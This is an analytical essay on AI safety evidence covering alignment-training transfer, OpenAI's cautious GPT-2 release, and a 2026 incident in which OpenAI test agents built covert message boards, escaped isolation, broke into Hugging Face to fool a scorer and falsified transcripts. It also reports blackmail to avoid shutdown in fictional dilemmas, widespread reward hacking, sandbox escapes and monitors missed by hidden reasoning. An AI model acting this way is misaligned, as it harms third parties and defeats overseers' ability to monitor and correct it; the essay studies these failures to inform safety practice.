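Hubinger lowered the first estimate because developers had trained much larger text predictors and the problem had not appeared. That did not reassure Hubinger about training on long tasks, which developers had done little of. A model that learns to run a business for profit, for example, might also learn that gathering resources and influence and avoiding shutdown would help it make money.

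OpenAI's report on its long-running model, published eight months later, supports Hubinger's expectation that longer tasks would bring new problems, but not the more frightening idea that models would conceal them. In one incident, the model told the user that it was getting around a security check.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is less reassured by visible misbehavior. When a developer penalizes a model for cheating, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano argues that recent evidence makes the second outcome look more likely. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

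Christiano also argues that gradual progress can be a reason for caution. On this view, a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face to earn a reward and one that tries to take over the US government may differ only in ability. If models change little from one generation to the next, their faults can carry over as easily as their good behavior.

A commenter asked how existing methods could work for superhuman AI when they had not fully aligned current models. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. Current models have not reached that point, and developers could apply the existing methods much more thoroughly than they do. A 70–80% chance that the methods hold up does not mean a 70–80% chance of safety, because a developer might still apply them badly.

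The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt likewise thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. This makes a good record a weaker reason to do less safety work, since that work may have produced the record.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model in one kind of situation and observing it in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* after Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

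They traced the problem mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with Claude, but not once the model could use tools and act by itself, so the developer's good experience with chatbots did not carry over to agents.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of closing the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different forms of extra training, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. A token is a word or part of a word.

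| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on this test. The advice examples looked much less like the test, but they did better in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had mostly fixed the behavior the researchers were measuring. The researchers warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

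Leike notes that misbehavior in these dilemmas fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Opus 4.5, which had no such training, also scored zero, and it misbehaved far less often than Sonnet 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. A score of zero on this test therefore doesn't show that a model is likely to behave well elsewhere. The improvement Leike reports in the wider audits is better evidence of progress.

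Other methods in the study carried over too. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models become more capable.

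In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained, which is direct evidence that a remedy can transfer to a larger model. However, the researchers chose faults that public tests could already measure, so the result provides little evidence about faults that a stronger model conceals.

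The same training can also affect different models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A developer that changes the earlier stages of training therefore can't assume that its usual alignment training will have the usual result.

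By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was fairly pessimistic about alignment training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some methods generalized well and the most obvious one did not. A developer needs to show that each method generalizes, using situations unlike those in training.

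### Counting an old release as part of a trial

If safety evidence from weaker models only partly applies to a stronger one, a developer can count each earlier release as a fraction of a trial of the new model. In the earlier example, a developer thought disaster rates of 0.1% and 5% per release equally likely. After 30 releases without a disaster, the probability of the higher rate fell to 18%, assuming each release counted as a full trial.

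If each release counts as only one fifth of a trial, the developer has the equivalent of six trials. The chance of six trials without a disaster is 99.4% at the lower rate and 73.5% at the higher one, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. The table shows the results for other fractions.

| Value of each old release | Equivalent trials | Probability that the rate is 5% | Average risk for the new release |
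|---|---|---|---|
| Full trial | 30 | 18% | 1.0% |
| One half | 15 | 32% | 1.7% |
| One fifth | 6 | 43% | 2.2% |
| One twentieth | 1.5 | 48% | 2.5% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 2.55% |

If each safe release provided one fifth as much evidence as a full trial, the developer would need 150 safe releases to learn as much as it would from 30 full trials. At one release every three weeks, that would take almost nine years.

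This method assumes that a large number of old releases can make up for their limited relevance. That is reasonable if the new model differs from the old ones only by degree, but not if a danger appears only above a capability level that none of them reached. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new model has the same disaster rate as the old ones, and an 80% chance that their record is irrelevant to it. After 30 clean releases, the probability of the higher rate is 44%, almost the same as before. After 300, it is about 5% if each release counts as one fifth of a trial, but still 40% if the whole record may be irrelevant. Further releases of weaker models cannot bring the probability below 40% in that second case.

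The two calculations give nearly the same answer for a short record, so a developer could easily overlook how they differ. The difference matters most to a company that has released many models and is about to cross a new threshold.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The fraction of the safety record that should carry over to a new model depends on the danger. For misuse, much of the record is about people, and many of the same people will use the next model. The developer can still use what it has learned about how they attack, and it can try old attacks on the new safeguards. A fairly large fraction is reasonable if dangerous-capability evaluations show that the new model offers little more help with misuse than the last, and if its safeguards and users are similar. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is the kind of evidence that could support this.

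The record of safe releases should be given almost no weight once a new model can give help that no earlier model could. There may have been no attacks only because the people who wanted to carry them out could not get enough help. The record would also be weaker evidence if more people had access to the new model's most dangerous abilities.

Accidents, in which a model does damage while carrying out a task, are easier to learn about because small ones are fairly common. A developer can compare how often two models exceed their permissions when given the same tasks and tools. If the rates are similar over many long tasks, the older model's record deserves considerable weight. It deserves much less if the new model works for days instead of minutes, or can change systems the old one could only read.

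Known faults may carry over to stronger models more reliably than good behavior does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company attributed them partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task, both described in its earlier system cards. A developer should expect such a fault to persist until it has trained the fault out and checked the result in unfamiliar situations.

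A record of safe releases deserves the least weight as evidence about loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction and people can't regain control. Weaker models may have been unable to escape even if they were inclined to. A capable model that intended to wait for a good opportunity would also behave well until it had one, so a developer couldn't use its record to distinguish it from a safe model.

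The fraction should shrink further as models recognize more tests and reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read this reasoning may therefore miss more of what the model is doing, and a clean result from them is weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models.

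Better evidence about loss of control would have to come from methods that do not depend on a model's outward behavior. Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Hubinger recommends testing detection methods on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, so that they know what the methods should find. If a method reliably detected hidden misalignment in such models, including ones as capable as the next release, a developer could apply it to the new model and rely less on the record of earlier models.

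## Whether the caution over GPT-2 and its successors was excessive

In 2019, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then found no strong evidence of misuse. The company has since described its caution as outsized. The looser practice that followed may be ordinary learning if the caution was excessive, but if it was reasonable, a developer that remembers it as a mistake may lower its standards for no good reason.

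### The staged release of 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and give the field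 time to discuss what to publish.

In May, OpenAI settled on a staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each, while selected researchers examined the versions not yet published. The table shows the four stages, with scores from a survey in which researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found each model's text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
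|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | — |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

An earlier Cornell study had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

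OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text. That was too low to use alone, and in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system might need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Suppose, for example, that a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be wrong.

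OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on November 5 (Synced, 2019). By then, it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI monitored public forums, so it could easily have missed people who misused the model and kept quiet about it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark et al., 2019) gives the company's full account of the release process.

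OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because it scored only 0.19 points higher than the version already public. That comparison is a sensible way to estimate the harm of one more release, since nobody could withdraw the smaller model. But NASA's reviewers also came to accept more and more O-ring damage by comparing each step only with the previous one.

### Judging the decision apart from its outcome

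Many researchers objected at once. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI only wanted headlines. EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

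The later lack of misuse does not settle whether the caution was excessive. A decision to wait can be sound given what people knew at the time, even if no harm follows. The predicted harms can also be real while the delay does nothing to prevent them, or has drawbacks that outweigh the harm it prevents.

Whether harm occurs is weak evidence of whether a delay was justified, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that releasing a model immediately has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and that a delay would prevent half of that harm but cost $1 million in lost research. The delay is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million. Yet in 19 cases out of 20, immediate release would have caused no harm, and the delay would look like a waste of $1 million.

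If the chance of harm is only 1%, waiting prevents an expected loss of $500,000 and is not worth the cost. But a harmless release is almost equally likely whether the chance of harm is 1% or 5%. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally plausible would still give the 5% estimate a probability of 49% after one harmless release.

A precaution is miscalibrated when it is stronger or weaker than the evidence available at the time supports. A developer can make this mistake by misjudging either the danger or how much the precaution helps. In the example with a 5% chance of harm, a delay that prevents only a tenth of the harm saves an expected $500,000 and is excessive, even though the danger is real.

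OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was most vulnerable to this second kind of error. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained one with over five times as many parameters. Anyone with the money and skill to run a serious disinformation campaign could probably have obtained a similar model. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, though it kept the most convenient version from less skilled users for a few months.

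The caution over GPT-2 did produce knowledge. Outside researchers measured how persuasive the model's text was and how hard it was to detect, and OpenAI released the final model with a detector. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

The caution also seems to have done only modest harm. Most researchers waited nine months for the full model but had a model half its size after six. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, suspects in *Import AI 375* (2024) that by breaking the field's norm of openness, OpenAI also provoked others into building and publishing their own versions to prove it wrong. That is plausible but hard to test. But Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and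 staged their own releases.

On balance, a short staged release was a reasonable choice in February 2019. Nobody had measured how persuasive such a model was. OpenAI could end a delay at any time, but it couldn't take back the model's weights (the parameters that let anyone run it) once they were published. The critics were right that OpenAI had little evidence for most of the harms it listed. This lack of evidence was a good reason to keep the delay short and use it for research, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

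### OpenAI's later account and Brundage's objection

In March 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It linked this approach to its former belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier wording, in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate".

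Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2, rejected this account. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, which Brundage called "100% consistent" with the company's current philosophy. Many security experts had thanked the company at the time.

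The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In the February announcement, OpenAI raised concerns about spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a leap to human-level AI. It also predicted that performance would keep improving with more data and computing power. Clark's account also points to steady progress, because he remembers that the team looked at GPT-2 and saw the successors that anyone could build by scaling it up.

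But "100% consistent" goes too far. In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it announced the staged release in May. OpenAI's later account suggests that the decision was also partly practice for more dangerous models, though not necessarily for ones that would appear suddenly. The company said the decision might be an early case of the reduced publishing it expected safety concerns to require, and hoped it would help the field develop norms.

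The disagreement matters because how a company remembers its old precautions affects what it considers normal. OpenAI has little reason to withhold another model if it withheld GPT-2 only because of a theory it has since abandoned. But if it withheld GPT-2 because it could not yet tell how people would misuse a new ability, the same reason applies whenever a model gains a new ability. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI had not made the case that its new standards were better than its earlier ones.

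Mowshowitz argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of releasing a model gradually is to test such fears while it is still possible to turn the model off. OpenAI could have canceled the next stage of the release, but it could not turn off the versions it had already published.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 behind a service

OpenAI kept control over GPT-3 by offering it through an online service from June 2020 without publishing the weights. Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each product built on the model before it could go live. OpenAI said that it could cut off harmful uses of a service but not of a published model, and that selling access would pay for its research. Because the restriction also served OpenAI's commercial interests, it is weaker evidence of caution than the delay of GPT-2, which earned the company no revenue.

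The service also let OpenAI watch how people used the model. By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, according to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Some were promoting dubious medical products and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not expected either to be so common, and its rules had concentrated on political disinformation. This suggests that OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in 2019 partly because it could not see most of what people did with GPT-2, although GPT-3 was more capable and people may not have misused GPT-2 in the same ways.

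One of OpenAI's precautions was to limit the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. When it tested longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the limit had little effect on violations, and it came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. This is a clear case of calibrated learning, because OpenAI measured the precaution's effect instead of pointing out that nothing terrible had happened. OpenAI (2021) likewise cited progress on safeguards as the reason it removed the waiting list in November 2021.

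GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it the following March after about six months of safety work. More than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave, and the company used some of their findings to train it to refuse requests such as how to make dangerous chemicals. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. Unlike the delay of GPT-2, which left that model unchanged, this work made GPT-4 safer, which was a benefit even if releasing it earlier would not have caused a disaster.

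*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that OpenAI's chat service gave the public only a small window into GPT-4, and that a full model is vastly more powerful than any service built on it. On this view, keeping the weights private as a precaution also reserves that power for the company, even after the service is released. The essay concedes that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will not be used for harm, so its argument depends on whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger.

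### Llama and the return to open weights

Other developers soon made such control harder to keep. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. In February 2023, Meta limited access to the weights of its first Llama language model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

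Llama was far more capable than GPT-2, and its spread led to no known catastrophe. This is some evidence that fears about open models of that period were too strong. It is much weaker evidence about later models, because Llama in 2023 could not give the kind of help with hacking that GPT-6 Astra can. The spread of Llama also reduced the benefit of withholding any similar model, since a malicious user could download Llama instead. A developer can reasonably relax a precaution for that reason, but it should say that the precaution no longer works, not that the danger was imaginary.

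OpenAI published no new language-model weights between GPT-2 and August 2025. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a planned open-weight model for more safety tests, noting that the company could not withdraw the weights after release. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. Even this version did not reach the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

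OpenAI used this delay better than the one in 2019. It tested a specific danger against a threshold it had set in advance, and the result could have stopped the release. EFF had asked for that kind of assessment six years earlier. But OpenAI based part of its case for release on the finding that the model added little to the biological help already available from other open models, so the weakest precautions in the industry influenced what it considered acceptable.

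### Which fears came true

Five years later, Clark concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better models released much later. He also found that the effects had been less serious than the team expected. The team had not listed the most disruptive use so far, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

Clark thinks the team erred by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2. Few groups had OpenAI's skills, and misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. The precaution also became less useful as training costs fell. Clark estimates that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024.

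More of the fears have come true since Clark wrote. In 2025, an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers with AI-generated voice and text messages. In a large experiment that Clark describes in *Import AI 414*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at persuading people to choose an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The 2019 studies had found only that readers considered GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones.

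OpenAI feared that people would use its early coding models to write malicious software, and that harm has become more serious still. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. The intrusion at Hugging Face in 2026 involved no malicious user. The biological weapons attack that much current testing is meant to prevent has not occurred.

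These cases bear out the warnings about what language models would make possible, but they do not justify the delay of GPT-2, because a nine-month delay in 2019 could do little about an impersonation in 2025. A developer that wanted to use GPT-2 as a reason for less caution now would have to show that the early fears were baseless, and these cases are evidence against that.

### Whether early warnings cost credibility

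A false alarm can lead people to ignore later warnings. In a 2026 column, *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, the computer scientist John Thickstun recalls the GPT-2 announcement and argues that investors take OpenAI's warnings about the dangers of AI as evidence that the technology is powerful. In 2019, critics had likewise accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

The incentive is real and is a good reason to ask for evidence from outside the company. But the company also has incentives against raising alarms, since a warning can attract regulators and lawsuits, and a delay loses sales. The claim about the 2026 intrusion also differed from those about GPT-2 because it described damage already done to another company's systems, not damage that someone might do in future.

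It is unclear how much the GPT-2 episode reduced trust. People do not always become complacent after a false alarm, as Dow and Cutter found among South Carolina residents facing a second hurricane. Clark believes the larger mistake was making strong claims with few experiments to support them. For example, OpenAI had compared GPT-2's news articles with real ones but had done no experiment on impersonation.

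OpenAI also gave no probabilities or dates in 2019. The quiet year that followed would have been unsurprising if OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse within a year at 5%, but it would have given critics good evidence that the company was too afraid if the estimate had been 80%. Without a number, both sides could claim that events had proved them right, and six years later OpenAI and its former head of policy research were still arguing about what the caution had been for.

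## Accepting model behavior that nobody has explained

The warnings about GPT-2 concerned harm that people might do with a model, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own models did harm during a test by breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks and let the work continue, so the incident is a good case for examining whether a frontier developer has normalized deviance.

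### From the first messages to the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, traces it to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent (a model working through a task with software tools) needed a file it could not reach. It left a note asking for the file. The note was on Artifactory, a service that supplied software to the agents' closed-off environments. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which created a message board between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

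By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The report does not say what the team did next.

On June 26, agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued, and on July 4 the volume of activity made Artifactory unavailable.

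On July 5, responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a login the agents had shared, blocked the flaw they had used, and reported that flaw to Artifactory's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

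The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the following day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI investigated only after another internal alert on July 19, and found that its own agents were probably responsible.

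### OpenAI's case that the event was an outlier

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. But it describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which three things coincided: some tasks were impossible, the models could persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments.

Preliminary experiments after the incident give this view some support. When OpenAI ran the hacking test with the instructions and supporting software from its coding product, the models were less than 1% as likely to attack systems outside the task as they were in the simpler research setup. The behavior therefore depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI controls.

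However, those conditions were not rare inside the company. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. Its later review of one training run found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply as training went on. Agents had also been leaving each other messages for two months.

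### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

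The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to generate the test answers themselves within hours of setting up the new board, although early accounts said the agents had stolen the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained the answers. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record by appearing to run one command while running another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique.

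These findings are about the agents, so they cannot settle whether people at OpenAI had normalized anything. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, after the main decisions to continue had been made. The agreement also excluded the events in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the question of whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. The public account of who knew what before July 7 therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, so more may emerge.

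The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, interpreted the incident as much more alarming than OpenAI did. Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, which stronger models could later join and extend. The agents in this incident made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

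The evidence supports Cotra's claims about agents' abilities better than those about their goals. Hundreds of agents coordinated for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. But whenever METR saw an agent explain why it was tampering with its transcript, the aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Agents that cheat on a test do not necessarily seek lasting control of a company. Still, a human investigator would rely on the same transcripts, so the tampering could mislead people even if no agent intended it to.

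### Did OpenAI normalize a deviance?

In Vaughan's account, NASA's staff noticed a departure from the shuttle's design, judged the risk acceptable and later treated that judgment as a precedent. The events at OpenAI match the start of this sequence better than the end.

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and off the open internet, a more definite standard than most in frontier AI. The internal team in May and the responders in June both clearly recognized that agents were violating it.

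The June 27 advice comes closest to acceptance. The responders knew that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network, and the run continued. But OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice. The staff may have thought that the agents could get no further, or that such behavior was unremarkable in a hacking test. The advice would be an example of normalization only if they had come to accept the behavior because earlier cases had done no harm.

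On July 5, OpenAI shut down the service and blocked the flaw, so it did not accept the takeover. But it treated the problem as a software fault and resumed testing without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for such faults, and they soon found another. NASA's booster manager had made a similar mistake after flight 51-B, when he blamed the failed seal on one badly seated ring.

On the evidence so far, the incident does not meet the full definition of normalization of deviance. There is no public evidence that the June decision became a precedent. Nobody is known to have defended the July 7 restart by saying that the earlier message board had done no harm, and leaders who did not know about the board could not have made that argument. The sequence also took about six weeks, while NASA's took years.

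### Why the tests continued

Structural secrecy best explains the restart. One team had seen the message board in May and the responders had seen it in June, yet the leaders handling the July compromise did not know it existed. This could happen without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI's later report shows that some staff knew about the agents' activity before the crash in early July, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Rogero (2026) is therefore not quite right to write, in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, that OpenAI "remained ignorant" of the activity until the crash.

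The volume of data made this worse. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning more on the agents its staff used for coding than on research tests. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect misbehavior in one transcript is different from raising an alert across millions. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and plans clearer rules on who can stop work, which suggests that it accepts much of this diagnosis.

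Structural secrecy is also a convenient explanation for senior managers, and no outsider has published a check of it. It does not explain the advice of June 27, because the responders had found the message board themselves.

That advice looks more like a misjudgment of a new danger. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. The company had also turned off some safeguards to test how well the models could hack, so a responder who saw an agent hacking during the test could easily have underestimated the danger.

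This defense is weaker for the decision to restart. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, describes two earlier escapes. In April, Anthropic disclosed that researchers had told an early version of Mythos to try to break out of its test environment, and that it had succeeded and emailed one of them. In May, OpenAI said that an internal model told to post test results internally had got around its restrictions and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. By July 5, OpenAI also knew that agents had taken over one of its own systems. The scale of the attack on Hugging Face was new, but OpenAI already had good evidence that its models would get around their restrictions to finish a task.

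Normalization may still have played a part, if staff had seen models cheat so often that one more case did not alarm them. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. It is unclear how many people knew this before the attack. To find out whether normalization affected the June decision, an investigator would need to know what reasons the on-call staff gave and whether they had dismissed similar alerts before.

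### Cheating as an expected nuisance

In its report, OpenAI calls reward hacking a "long-standing problem" present in all current frontier models and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Developers can expect a fault without accepting it, but if every model cheats, a worrying case can be overlooked among the ordinary ones, much as the O-ring damage was among the shuttle's many other anomalies.

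Rogero collects evidence of how common cheating has become. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. In June, the coding company Cursor used an AI auditor to examine Claude Opus 4.8's work on another benchmark, and judged that 63% of the model's successes came from retrieving a known solution. Telling a model not to cheat may not help. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when told to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

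By June 2026, cheating had made an important measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

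| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may be correct, but METR could not draw it from the test it had planned to use.

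METR nevertheless called Sol's open misbehavior "a reassuring sign". It reasoned that a developer that notices and reports crude cheating would probably also notice something worse. METR published this on June 26, the same day that agents took over Artifactory. The alert on June 27 showed a gap in this argument, because OpenAI detected the misbehavior and the run continued anyway. METR did warn that if future models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to avoid detection.

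In May 2026, METR published a list of 44 incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents had escaped from test environments, fabricated results and tried to hide what they had done. The list shows that such behavior is widespread, but it does not measure how often it happens. The four companies had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, which they had little reason to do if they thought the behavior unimportant.

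After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs going back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. According to Defense One (2026), the models had been told they had no real internet access, so they treated the systems they could reach as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew they were attacking Hugging Face. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

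Anthropic had not noticed these intrusions, so it had not come to accept them. That is a failure of monitoring, and normalization would explain it only if the company had stopped looking because nothing had gone wrong. Three incidents among so many runs would also be easy to miss in spot checks. But the review shows that Anthropic could have found them earlier, and the company searched for them only after a competitor's models had caused a public incident.

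### Can a developer manage a flaw without fully explaining it?

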